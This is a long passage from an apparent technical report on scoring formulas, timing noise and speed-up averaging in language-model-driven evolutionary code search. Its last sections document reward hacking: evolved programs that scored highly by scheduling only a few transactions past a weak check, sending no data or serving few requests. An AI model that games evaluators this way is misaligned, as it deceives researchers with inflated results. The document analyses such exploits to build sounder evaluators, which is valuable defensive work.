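A ceiling on the runtime term also helps readers tell how much of a gain came from solution quality. Cheng and colleagues give a score of 0.692 for GGR and 0.7755 for the best program from a later experiment, a rise of 0.0835. With a weight of 0.05, runtime can account for at most 0.05 of that rise, so at least 0.0335 came from the hit rate, which must have risen by at least 0.0335/0.95, or 3.5 percentage points. This minimum holds for both versions with the 0.95 weight, since both runtime terms lie between 0 and 1. It would not hold with equal weights, but the scores fit the 0.95 weight. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, which states that weight, reports average best scores in a similar range, from 0.714 to 0.721.

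The 0.7755 came from a test of starting programs. OpenEvolve divides its candidates into populations called islands. No run scored above 0.74 when every island began with GGR, but one run reached 0.7755 when the islands began with structurally different programs. Speed alone could not explain the 0.7755. In principle it could explain the 0.74, which is 0.048 above GGR's score, but only if GGR were very slow and its successor almost instantaneous.

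Most published comparisons on this task fall within that margin. In the main experiment of *Let the Barbarians In*, three search systems with two language models each averaged between 0.710 and 0.729. These gains over GGR could come from better hit rates, faster programs or both, and the composite score doesn't show which. The three methods in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* all started from a simple program that sorts the columns and rows, and their scores differ by at most 0.007. A 1.7-second difference in runtime would produce the same gap under the 12-second formula.

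For large jobs, even a weight of 0.05 on runtime may be too high. Under the 12-second formula, one point of hit rate adds 0.0095 to the score, as much as cutting runtime by 2.3 seconds. Liu and colleagues give an example of a query that takes 30 minutes, and say that reused text is two to ten times cheaper to process. If processing time falls in proportion to cost, one point of hit rate saves between 9 and 16 seconds on a 30-minute job, which is four to seven times the 2.3 seconds implied by the formula. The weights would be about right for a job of four to eight minutes. This comparison is rough, because a table that takes a model half an hour to process also takes longer to reorder.

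Under the 12-second formula, another second of runtime is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.44 percentage points of hit rate. *LEVI* (2026) prints an evolved program for the task that spends time on a more careful search. When the table has few columns, the program tries different column orders on a sample of the rows. Otherwise, it adds columns one at a time according to how much repetition each creates. A comment in the code sets a target runtime of under 10 seconds. A program that took the whole 10 seconds would lose 0.042 relative to an instantaneous one, so the extra work would have to add 4.4 percentage points of hit rate to make up the difference.

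### Normalising and saturation

In the formula 1/(1 + t), the 1 in the denominator stands for one second, so changing the unit of t has the same effect as changing the weight. If the evaluator measured t in milliseconds, a program that took one second would get 1/1,001 rather than 1/2, and its runtime would add almost nothing to the score.

Normalising removes the units. Google Cloud recommends dividing each measure by its value for the starting program, so that every measure begins at 1, and only then applying weights. For quality q and runtime t, with starting values q₀ and t₀, this gives

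score = w₁ × q/q₀ − w₂ × t/t₀

With equal weights, a gain of one percent of the starting program's quality offsets an increase of one percent of its runtime. This is easier to think about than points per second, but it makes the trade-off between quality and seconds depend on the starting program. If that program has a quality of 0.60 and takes 10 seconds, raising the quality by 0.06 improves the score as much as saving one second. If it takes 100 seconds, the same gain in quality is worth as much as saving ten seconds. A researcher who starts with a deliberately slow program therefore makes each second count for less without changing the weights.

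The effect of speed on the score also depends on whether the designer uses the normalised runtime t/t₀ or its inverse, the speed-up t₀/t. The normalised runtime can only fall from 1 towards 0, so speed can add at most w₂ to the score. The speed-up has no upper limit, and the first tenfold improvement raises it from 1 to 10 and the next from 10 to 100.

A term with a ceiling eventually saturates, meaning further improvement barely changes it. Under 1/(1 + t), where t is the runtime in seconds, halving the runtime adds 0.17 to the runtime term for a program that takes 1.4 seconds, but only 0.005 for one that takes 0.01 seconds and 0.01 for one that takes 100 seconds. A designer can move the sensitive region by using 1/(1 + t/t₀), which equals one half when the runtime is t₀. If useful programs take about 20 milliseconds, t₀ should be near 20 milliseconds, because the one-second version would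 give them all about 0.98 on runtime.

Saturation at the fast end is often desirable because it stops the search from sacrificing quality to save microseconds. At the slow end, it can hide progress. Under the 12-second formula, a program that takes 13 seconds and one that takes ten minutes both score zero for speed, so cutting the runtime from ten minutes to 13 seconds brings no reward. Slow programs can still be worth keeping. Cheng and colleagues report an LLM-SQL program that hit a 600-second time limit. An automatic retry they had added turned it into a version that took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

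### Stated and effective weights

Even after normalising, a measure's influence on the ranking depends on its effective weight rather than its stated weight. The effective weight is how far the measure's term moves the score over the range of values that occurs. Suppose the serious candidates in an LLM-SQL run have hit rates between 0.68 and 0.78 and runtimes between 1 and 10 seconds. The table shows how far each term can move the score.

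| Score | Movement from hit rate | Movement from runtime | Runtime's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95/0.05, 1/(1 + t) | 0.095 | 0.020 | 18% |
| 0.95/0.05, straight line to 12 s | 0.095 | 0.038 | 28% |
| 0.5/0.5, 1/(1 + t) | 0.050 | 0.205 | 80% |

A stated runtime weight of 5 percent thus acts more like 18 or 28 percent, because the hit rates are bunched together while the runtimes are spread out. For the same reason, runtime accounts for four-fifths of the variation in the version with equal weights, so even calling that version "equally weighted" would be misleading. Effective weights can also change during a search. Once all the surviving candidates are fast, the runtime term no longer separates them, and their ranking depends on the hit rate.

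Multiplying the whole score by 100 doesn't change any of these ratios. Google Cloud still suggests it when scores are very small, because a language model that reads 0.0000001 and 0.00000001 in its prompt may not notice that the first is much better. It also recommends showing the model the separate measures as well as the total, so it can reason about the trade-off. The LLM-SQL evaluator does this by reporting the total runtime and the hit rate on each dataset beside the composite score.

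### Compromises that no weights can select

No value of w could select program F from the previous section (quality 0.70, runtime 0.43 seconds). Its runtime term is 1/1.43 = 0.699, so by the condition derived above, F beats B only if w is below 0.525 and beats C only if w is above 0.677.

If we plot each program as a point, with quality on one axis and the runtime term on the other, programs with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the last program this line touches as it slides outward, towards higher values on both axes. F lies below the straight line from B to C, so either B or C scores higher than F whatever the weights. At F's quality, the line from B to C has a runtime term of 0.763, and F would have to run in less than 0.31 seconds to rise above it.

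In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives for Pareto set generation in multicriteria optimization problems*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for the general result that weighted sums can reach every part of a Pareto frontier only if the frontier is convex. Convex here means that the frontier bulges outward and has no dents. They also examined why evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced compromises, even on a convex frontier. The invented programs show a similar unevenness. As w rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, D wins once, C four times and B four times. A never wins in this range because it wins only when w is above 0.953.

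The choice of runtime term can create or remove a dent. If F took 0.35 seconds, no weights would select it under 1/(1 + t), but under the straight line to 12 seconds it would win for any w between about 0.17 and 0.23. So a designer who can't find weights that favour a program they like should try another runtime term, or a quality gate, before concluding that the program is a bad compromise.

### Choosing the numbers

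Published advice is mostly about the form of the score, with little about the weights. Google Cloud recommends keeping the weight of any secondary measure low enough that the search doesn't improve it at the expense of the real goal, but gives no procedure for finding the right values.

Letting the software choose the weights can be worse. SkyDiscover, an open framework for running these searches, uses the evaluator's composite score if there is one and otherwise averages every number the evaluator returns. If the evaluator returned only quality and runtime in seconds, A would score (0.90 + 10)/2 = 5.45 and B would score (0.88 + 1)/2 = 0.94. The slower program would win because the average counts each extra second as an improvement.

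Some requirements should not be traded off against quality or speed. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends returning a large negative score, such as −10,000, for programs that fail validation. Cheng and colleagues prefer graded penalties, because an invalid program may still contain a useful idea. Both aims can be met if the composite score runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting 2 from every invalid program's score puts all of them below every valid program, while still ranking the more promising failures above the rest.

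Before running a long search, a designer can test the weights by scoring a handful of known programs, including a slow good one, a fast mediocre one and one that returns a worthless answer at once, and checking whether the ranking matches the designer's own. This takes a few minutes and catches gross errors, such as the worthless program beating the slow good one. It can't cover every trade-off between quality and runtime that will turn up among thousands of candidates.

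Cheng and colleagues had trouble weighing load balance against runtime, and they propose that future systems learn the weights from people's preferences. A system would show a researcher pairs of solutions, one faster and the other better balanced, and infer the scoring function from the researcher's choices. They also suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which would infer the scoring function from examples of solutions the researcher considers good.

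Such a system could use the condition for a fast program to win to turn each answer into a bound on w. If a researcher prefers B to C, w must be above 0.594. If the researcher also prefers B to A, w must be below 0.953. A good next question would compare B with a program of quality 0.83 that takes 0.48 seconds, because the threshold for that pair is 0.78 and either answer would roughly halve the remaining range. Most people would find it easier to answer these questions than to name a weight. The answers can also rule out every weight, because a researcher can consistently prefer F to both B and C, but no weighted sum of quality and 1/(1 + t) ranks F above both.

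Learned weights do not fix a bad runtime term, though. Suppose the system assumed a term of 1/t, with t in seconds, and the researcher again preferred B to both A and C. Those answers would put w between 0.970 and 0.978. At w = 0.975, B scores 0.883, A 0.880 and C 0.835, which matches the researcher's preferences, but D, which the researcher never saw, ranks above all three with a score of 25.

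## How runtime is measured and averaged

A runtime term is based on a measured number of seconds, which depends on what the timer covers, which clock it uses and what else the machine is doing. Small measurement errors matter more than usual in a search, because picking the best of many noisy timings favours programs whose measured times were low by chance.

### What the timer covers

To run a Python program, the computer starts a process, imports libraries, perhaps compiles some code, loads the data and runs the algorithm. An evaluator can choose which of these steps to time. Suppose start-up and imports take 2 seconds, and the algorithm takes 1 second in the baseline and 0.1 seconds in the candidate. The speed-up is 10 if the evaluator times only the algorithm, but about 1.4 (3/2.1) if the evaluator times the whole process.

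The first figure suits a service that imports its libraries once and then runs for weeks, and the second suits a tool that someone restarts for each use. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the timer's boundaries separately for each of 32 scientific computing tasks. For GROMACS, which simulates molecules, the timer covers the simulation but not compilation or the preparation of the input. For a text-generation task, it covers loading the model, generating text, saving the state and recovering it in a new process.

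Some Python tools compile a function the first time a program calls it, so the first call can take seconds and later ones milliseconds. Many evaluators therefore make an untimed warm-up run first. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 722 small numerical programs, gives the baseline and the candidate one warm-up each. It also changes the input between timed runs so that a candidate can't reuse a stored answer. Timing after a warm-up gives a fair picture of repeated use, but it leaves out the compilation time that a one-time user would have to wait through.

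Timing work on a graphics processor (GPU) takes extra care because the main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a timer that stops too early measures only the handover. HPCAgent-Bench waits for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. It also puts the data on the GPU before the clock starts, so the score excludes copying time. That is reasonable if the data would already be there in normal use, but it understates the runtime of a program whose users must copy the data each time.

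The evaluator's own work, such as generating inputs and checking answers, should stay outside the timer. *FasterPy* (2025) describes a revised timing program that, among other changes, records the time immediately before and after the tested code. It nearly halved the average standard deviation between runs, from 0.173 to 0.092. (A candidate that can alter the timer itself is a separate problem.)

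### Wall-clock time, processor time and instruction counts

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between start and finish. Processor time is the total time that processor cores spend on the program. If a program spreads 8 seconds of work evenly over eight cores, it takes about 1 second of wall-clock time and 8 seconds of processor time. If a program computes for 1 second and then waits 5 seconds for a disk, it takes 6 seconds of wall-clock time and 1 second of processor time.

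Processor time leaves out the time a program spends waiting for its turn, so other jobs affect it less. But it doesn't reflect the time saved by using several cores at once, one of the main ways to make a program faster. In an analysis of 476 runs by AI agents on Accelerate Bench, the runs that used parallel cores or vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) reached a correct speed-up of at least 1.25 most often, 63 percent of the time. Processor time would not show whatever part of those gains came from extra cores.

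An evaluator can also count the machine instructions a program executes. The count barely changes from run to run, even on a busy machine, so it suits a search that needs repeatable scores. But a candidate can execute fewer instructions and still run more slowly, because some instructions take much longer than others. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers the processor already holds. Budanaz and colleagues note that some work on code optimisation uses instruction counts, though their own benchmark uses measured time. Counts are still useful for checking timings. If two versions of a single-threaded program execute almost the same instructions in the same order, a 10 percent difference in their timings is probably noise.

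### How much the same code varies

To test Accelerate Bench's timer, its developers submitted the unmodified starting program for each of the 32 tasks, which should give a speed-up of exactly 1. The measured values ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. Errors of this size matter little for a program that runs twice as fast as the baseline, but they could hide a gain of 5 percent.

Settings outside the source code can affect runtime far more. One unchanged GROMACS program ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline speed depending only on how the developers compiled and launched it. An evaluator therefore has to hold these settings constant or, as Accelerate Bench does, let the candidate improve them.

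Hardware also affects the results. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPU programs written by the model DeepSeek R1. On one set of tasks, 36 percent of the programs were correct and faster than the baseline on one type of GPU, compared with 47 percent on another. Budanaz and colleagues timed their agents' programs again on a second machine. The average speed-up of the C programs was 1.6 times as high there, because the machine had 72 cores and the programs made better use of them than the baseline did. But the order of the speed-ups across tasks stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

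Small speedups are the least likely to hold when code runs on a different machine. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) timed, on several machines, the human-written improvements that three benchmarks use as references. Only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 tasks and 39 of GSO's 102 still met their own benchmark's entry rule. SWE-Perf had accepted any reference that cut runtime by more than 5 percent, and many of its references made almost no difference.

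*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on four benchmarks of short Python functions. Each of the 1,538 tasks has an ordinary solution and one labelled as faster. Two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once. When Le and colleagues ran both versions 30 times, the version labelled as faster was significantly faster in 6 percent of tasks.

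Noise was only part of the reason. In a sample of 308 tasks without a significant difference, 99 of the supposedly faster programs contained no meaningful improvement. The other 209 did, but the test inputs were too small or too easy to show it. For example, a better algorithm may save hours on a million items but no measurable time on four. Harder inputs can reveal such an improvement when repeated timing can't. New tests written by language models revealed a significant improvement in about a quarter of 1,345 such tasks.

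Repeating measurements may not remove errors caused by competing jobs. If the evaluator times the baseline on an idle machine and then times the candidate while another job uses half the processor, a candidate that is twice as fast will appear no faster. Searches that evaluate several candidates at once on the same machine create this problem themselves. Alternating between baseline and candidate runs helps because both then face similar conditions.

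### How a search selects lucky timings

Suppose a search produces 100 programs that all take 1 second, and the evaluator times each one once, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 5 percent. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the best program appears to take 12.5 percent less time than average, even though all the programs are equally fast and none exploits the benchmark.

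| Identical programs | Apparent saving of the best, one timing each | Apparent saving, average of nine timings each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.3% | 6.4% |

The noise can also hide real progress. If one of the 100 programs is truly 5 percent faster than the others, it comes first only about 8 percent of the time when each program is timed once, compared with about two-thirds of the time when nine timings are averaged.

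An error of this size can change the result of a comparison even when runtime has a small weight. Under the 12-second LLM-SQL formula, a 12.5 percent error on a program that takes 10 seconds adds 0.005 to the score. The scores of the three methods compared in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* differed by at most 0.007.

Lucky scores also make it harder for a search to improve. If the software keeps the best timing so far as the record, the next equally good program has only a 1 in 101 chance of beating it. Even a program that is actually faster may fail to beat a record set by a lucky timing.

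Cheng and colleagues found that noise hampered searches on NS3, an ADRS task about controlling congestion in a data centre's network. The noise came from the simulator, which starts data flows at random moments within a 10-millisecond window, but timing noise would affect a search in the same way. One search framework, GEPA, fully evaluates a new program only if it first beats its parent on a small sample. On NS3 it rejected 89 to 97 percent of proposals. With GPT-5 writing the programs, all three GEPA runs ended at 68.97, the score of the published algorithm, while OpenEvolve, which has no such preliminary test, averaged 92.24.

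Cheng and colleagues blame the noisy comparisons for rejecting valid proposals. Noise plausibly explains some of the rejections, but it can't explain the whole rejection rate. If noise is equally likely to favor either program in a fresh comparison, it will cause fewer than half of the truly better proposals to be rejected. Most of the rejected programs were therefore probably no better than their parents, as one would expect in any search.

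They advise scoring each candidate by the median of several evaluations, which protects against an occasional disturbance. If five timings are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30 seconds because another job interfered once, the mean is 14 seconds and the median is 10. They also isolated their load-balancing experiments from other jobs, since runtime on that task depends on the hardware.

Budanaz and colleagues add a statistical test. If the candidate's timings rank significantly lower or higher than the baseline's, at the 10 percent level, they record the measured speed-up or slowdown. Otherwise they record a speed-up of 1. The rule changed 215 of 8,764 results. It works well for a single submission, but if a search tries 100 programs identical to the baseline, up to about ten could still be recorded as faster. The program a search selects therefore needs new timings that were not used to select it.

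### What repeated timing costs

Averaging n independent timings divides the noise by the square root of n, so reducing the noise from 5 percent to 1 percent takes 25 timings. If each run takes 10 seconds, timing 100 candidates once takes 17 minutes, and timing each of them 25 times takes almost seven hours. Most ADRS searches finish in a few hours, so the timing could take longer than the rest of the search.

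The evaluator can save time by using most of the runs on the programs that might win. It could time all 100 candidates three times and then time the best ten another 25 times each. That takes 550 runs instead of 2,500, or about an hour and a half. The winner of the second round will still look about 1.5 percent too fast if the ten finalists are equally good, so the published figure should come from a final set of timings for that program alone. With only three timings per candidate, the first round may also eliminate a program that is slightly better than the rest.

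HPCAgent-Bench also saves time by taking fewer measurements before the final grading. While an agent was working, the scoring tool timed its program on one input and reported the fastest of five runs. The final grade used four inputs with five runs each. Reporting the fastest run is defensible when disturbances can only slow a program down, but the median is safer when errors can make the measured time too long or too short.

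### Averaging speed-ups

An evaluator also has to combine results from several instances. Suppose a candidate has a speed-up of 0.5 on one instance, where it takes twice as long as the baseline, and 8 on another.

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (0.5 + 8)/2 | 4.25 |
| Geometric | √(0.5 × 8) | 2 |
| Harmonic | 2/(1/0.5 + 1/8) | 0.94 |

The same candidate is thus four times as fast as the baseline, twice as fast, or slightly slower.

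Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of speed-up ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. If a candidate program's speed-ups over the baseline are 0.5 and 8, their arithmetic mean is 4.25. The baseline's speed-ups over the candidate are then 2 and 0.125, with an arithmetic mean of 1.06, so each program appears faster than the other on average. The harmonic mean makes each appear slower than the other, at 0.94 for the candidate and 0.24 for the baseline. The geometric means are 2 and 0.5, which are consistent because they are reciprocals.

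In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the total time a set of programs takes. Smith reused an example from Fleming and Wallace in which processor Y takes 10 seconds on one program and 80 on another. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Y's arithmetic mean is 38 seconds, the worst of three processors, but its geometric mean is 23 seconds, the best.

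For rates, such as calculations per second, Smith recommended the harmonic mean, which equals total work divided by total time. For speed-ups, the harmonic mean equals the baseline's total time divided by the candidate's when the baseline takes equally long on every instance. If the baseline takes 10 seconds on each of the two instances above, the candidate takes 20 and 1.25 seconds, and the overall speed-up is 20/21.25, or 0.94. If the baseline takes 1 second on the first and 100 on the second, the candidate takes 2 and 12.5 seconds, and the overall speed-up is 101/14.5, or about 7. The harmonic mean is still 0.94, which is why Smith advised adding up the times before dividing by the baseline.

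The arithmetic mean is useful when the amount of time is fixed. Suppose a machine spends an hour on each kind of instance, and the baseline completes equal numbers of both. The candidate completes half as many of the first kind as the baseline and eight times as many of the second, or 4.25 times as many in total. The right mean therefore depends on whether the user has a fixed amount of work or a fixed amount of time. The geometric mean matches neither case, but it is a reasonable summary when nobody knows how often each kind of instance will occur.

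The harmonic mean has another advantage for automated search, which is that one exploited instance barely moves it. Suppose a candidate matches the baseline on nine instances and skips the work on the tenth, for an apparent speed-up of a million. The arithmetic mean is then about 100,000, the geometric mean about 4, and the harmonic mean about 1.11.

The choice of mean reverses the top two places on Accelerate Bench. Its main score is the average share of baseline time saved, with failed or slower programs counting as zero. A speed-up of s saves a share of 1 − 1/s, so the score equals 1 − 1/H, where H is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups with failures and slowdowns counted as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 67.4 percent (H = 3.07) and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.4 percent (H = 2.46), but Opus leads by geometric mean, 3.94 to 3.83. Three of the Opus runs count as failures because the provider's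 safety system stopped them, and failures lower the harmonic mean more than the geometric mean.

### AlgoTune

AlgoTune, a benchmark that Press and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks language models to speed up numerical functions, such as counting the connected parts of a graph or transforming a signal. It scores a model by the harmonic mean of its speed-ups across tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), says that AlgoTune has 154 tasks. They report that its evaluator uses 100 instances with ten repetitions each, interleaves its timings, and runs on eight processor cores with 16 gigabytes of memory. Evaluating one candidate on one task therefore takes 1,000 timed runs, or 100 seconds if each run takes a tenth of a second, not counting the time needed for the baseline.

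Researchers who use AlgoTune tasks in evolutionary searches often change this protocol. *EPOCH* (2026) describes one version that checks correctness before timing, then starts a fresh process, makes one warm-up run and combines three timed runs. Scores from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare.

*Towards Open Evolutionary Agents*, a report by the company Dria on 29 experiments, used OpenEvolve on 30 of the tasks. The best run, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a harmonic mean of 2.04. Its largest single speed-up was 95.78, for counting connected components. If that speed-up had been only 2, the overall score would still have been 1.97. Dria credits the 95-fold gain mainly to replacing depth-first search with breadth-first search. That explanation is doubtful because both methods visit every point and connection in the graph once.

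Dria's worst run scored 0.396, which is possible only if programs slower than the baseline pull the average below 1. Counting every slowdown as 1, as Accelerate Bench does, would raise the harmonic mean in the two-instance example from 0.94 to 1.78. Counting slowdowns this way is fair if the user can keep the baseline wherever the candidate is slower, but too generous if the user must use the same program for all instances without knowing in advance which ones it will slow down.

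The score of 0.396 came from a search that evaluated tasks one at a time. The same settings with 16 parallel workers scored 0.793, although competing jobs would normally make timings worse. Dria suggests several causes, including accumulated time-outs, but didn't time the same programs both ways, so the difference could come from the search or from the measurement.

More recent results cover fewer tasks. *SEDIMA* (2026) reports that one variant of its method scored 1.67 on the first 20 tasks, averaged over five models and three repeated runs.

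### Counting tasks above a threshold

KernelBench avoids averaging speed-ups altogether. It has 250 tasks, each a piece of machine-learning code in PyTorch, a widely used Python library, and a model must write a faster version for a GPU. The evaluator compares outputs on five random inputs and measures wall-clock time over repeated trials. Its score is

fast_p = (number of tasks where the program is correct and its speed-up is greater than p) / (number of tasks)

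Suppose a model attempts five tasks. One program is wrong, and the others have speed-ups of 0.8, 1.01, 1.5 and 4. Then fast₀, the share of correct programs, is 80 percent, fast₁ is 60 percent and fast₂ is 20 percent. A wrong program gets no credit at any threshold. Speed-ups on the same side of a threshold count equally, so a speed-up of 1.01 adds as much to fast₁ as a speed-up of 4 or a million.

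The result depends heavily on the baseline. On KernelBench's simplest tasks, 12 percent of DeepSeek R1's programs beat PyTorch in its default mode and 38 percent beat PyTorch's own compiler, which can add overhead on small jobs. *D2K-Bench* (2026) uses the first correct program written by Claude Fable 5 as the baseline, so its version of fast₁ measures how often one model beats another. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses a faster PyTorch setting and also reports the geometric mean. The best model it tested, GPT-5.5, reached only 0.88 on the tasks it solved, even though the score used the fastest correct program out of five.

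Reporting the best of several attempts reintroduces the selection problem. *KEET* (2026) emphasises the fastest of twenty attempts, because a user would keep that one, but also reports the average. Ouyang and colleagues define fast_p@k as the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct and beats the threshold. For the model DeepSeek-V3 on tasks that combine several operations, fast₁ rose from 4 percent with one attempt to 37 percent with 100. They attribute such gains to having more chances to write an error-free program with better optimisations.

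At a threshold of 1, however, noise alone could produce a perfect score. An exact copy of the baseline, timed once, has a 50 percent chance of appearing faster, so at least one of 100 copies is almost certain to pass. At a threshold of 1.25, a copy must appear to take 20 percent less time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percent and the evaluator knows the baseline's runtime precisely, that is a difference of four standard deviations, and the chance that any of the 100 copies passes is about 0.3 percent.

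## Programs that score well by doing less of the task

A program can be fast because it does a task badly or because it skips part of the task. Suppose the task is to put 100 database transactions in order. A program that uses an arbitrary order finishes quickly and returns a poor schedule, but the schedule includes all 100 transactions. A program that schedules only one transaction returns a partial solution, and the evaluator scores it as if it had scheduled all 100.

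Partial solutions are harder to deal with than the worthless program D from earlier sections. The evaluator gave D a quality of zero, so a designer could lower its rank by putting more weight on quality. A partial solution often gets a high quality score because it omits work. Suppose the quality of a delivery plan is the best known driving time, 400 minutes, divided by the plan's driving time. A complete plan that takes 500 minutes has a quality of 0.8. A plan that skips half the deliveries and takes 250 minutes has a quality of 1.6, and the program probably computes it faster too. If so, the program scores better on both quality and runtime, and it wins whatever the weights.

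### Which measures reward omission

A program can lower a total, such as driving minutes, money spent or load on a machine, by skipping items. It can also lower an average by skipping the items that take the most time or money. Measures that count completed work don't have this problem. A solver ranked by the number of problems it solves gains nothing by ignoring some of them, and penalised average runtime adds a penalty for each unsolved problem. If the score is a total time or cost, the evaluator has to check separately that nothing was skipped, by comparing the answer with an independent list of what the task requires.

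The LLM-SQL evaluator, whose code is in a collection of benchmark files that opens with *Cloudcast*, returns a score of 0 if the reordered table has a different number of rows or fewer characters than the original. Without these checks, a program could raise its hit rate and have less to sort by deleting rows that share little text with their neighbours. But the checks compare only totals, so a program that replaced some of the text with equally long repeated text would pass both.

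### A schedule with one transaction

The ADRS transaction-scheduling task had a weaker check. Each transaction is a series of reads and writes, and two transactions that use the same data item may have to wait for each other if either writes to it. The order therefore affects the makespan, the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last. The evaluator has three workloads of 100 transactions each. It counts one unit of time per operation, adds the three makespans and computes

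score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total makespan)

This formula turns the published scores back into makespans. The top score of 21,277 is 1,000,000/47, so the makespan was 46. The published human method's score of 2,724.8 is 1,000,000/367, which gives a makespan of 366. Oved and colleagues report both the score and the makespan for the other two rows.

| Program | Transactions scheduled | Total makespan | Score |
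|---|---|---|---|
| Published human method | 300 | 366 | 2,724.8 |
| Best program from EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| Best program from OpenEvolve | about 255 | 200 | 4,973 |
| Best program from AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 |

(EvoX and AdaEvolve are search methods like OpenEvolve. EvoX also evolves its rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant.)

The code shows how three transactions could pass. The check requires a schedule with n entries to contain the numbers 0 to n − 1, but it never compares n with 100. A schedule with one entry therefore passes if that entry is transaction 0. In the three workloads, transaction 0 takes 16, 21 and 9 units of time, a total of 46. An empty schedule would also pass the check, but it would crash the simulator, which looks up the first transaction. Since every other schedule that passes contains transaction 0, no program can score above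 21,277 without tampering with the simulator or the workloads.

The search's starting program contained a line requiring all transactions to be scheduled, but the line was in the region the model was allowed to edit, so a new version could omit it. The instructions in the same files give the lowest possible makespan as the goal and don't include the requirement that every transaction be scheduled.

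This task has no runtime term. The score reflects how long the database takes to run the schedule, not how long the candidate program takes to produce it. A runtime term would have rewarded the exploit even more, because a program needs almost no time to choose a single transaction.

OpenEvolve's best program is the more worrying of the two because its score looks believable. It dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads. It scored 13 percent higher than the best complete schedule, which is about the gain a researcher might hope for from a better algorithm. A score several times higher than any earlier one invites suspicion.

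### The IBM replay study

Oved and colleagues at IBM Research examined these programs in a study mainly about cost. They wanted to know whether evolutionary search is worth its cost compared with asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best. They had logs of 600 runs, each with 200 candidates made with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, covering the same three methods and five tasks as their first paper. For comparison, they generated 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

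Researchers usually make this comparison at equal numbers of candidates, which favours evolution. Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so each candidate uses more tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes). A candidate used an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, while an independent program used between 4,000 and 6,000. Oved and colleagues replayed the logs to find the best score each run had reached after a given number of tokens, then compared the two approaches at equal token counts. This gave independent sampling about six times as many attempts as before.

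Evolution had its largest advantage over independent sampling on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best score of 21,277 was 5.06 times the best independent score. The best independent program therefore scored about 4,200. The ratio was the same at equal numbers of candidates, because AdaEvolve found the exploit early and extra tokens could not improve on it. Apparently none of the 8,000 independent programs scheduled just one transaction per workload, since one such program would have matched AdaEvolve's score.

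To correct the scores, they re-executed programs and counted how many of the 300 transactions each one scheduled. They went through each run in order and kept the best score from a program that passed this coverage check. They re-executed a program only if its original score beat the best one kept so far, so the audit took about six executions per run instead of 200. They applied the same check to the independent programs. They dropped three runs in which programs using the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive.

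Removing the exploits reduced AdaEvolve's advantage from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because the best program from each of its 40 runs scheduled every transaction. Across all 15 combinations of task and method, evolution beat independent sampling by an average of 7 percent at equal token cost. With the exploits included, the average would have been about 35 percent, and one combination accounts for nearly all of the difference.

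An audit after the search can't recover the iterations spent on the exploit. In the worst scheduling run, more than a third of the candidates scored at the exploit's level. With a correct check, the search could have used those iterations on complete schedules. The corrected ratios therefore describe what the unaffected runs achieved, and the affected runs might have done better or worse.

The study also counted how often the best program of a run failed a check of this kind on each task.

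| Task | What the failing programs did | Runs affected | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduled only some transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Sent no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Cloudcast | Misstated the price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | Served as little as 2 percent of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a gate had already removed them |
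| Circle packing | Nothing found | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing found | 0 of 120 | None |

(Seven of Cloudcast's 120 best programs would not run again, which left 113.)

The last two tasks served as controls because their evaluators validate the answers themselves. The better control is the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Leaving out points would make this much easier, but the evaluator rejects any answer that doesn't place every point inside the triangle. In circle packing, the goal is a large total radius, so leaving out a circle usually lowers the score anyway. Heilbronn was also the only task on which evolution had a clear advantage at equal cost, 23 to 28 percent. On the other 12 combinations, the advantage was 5 percent or less.

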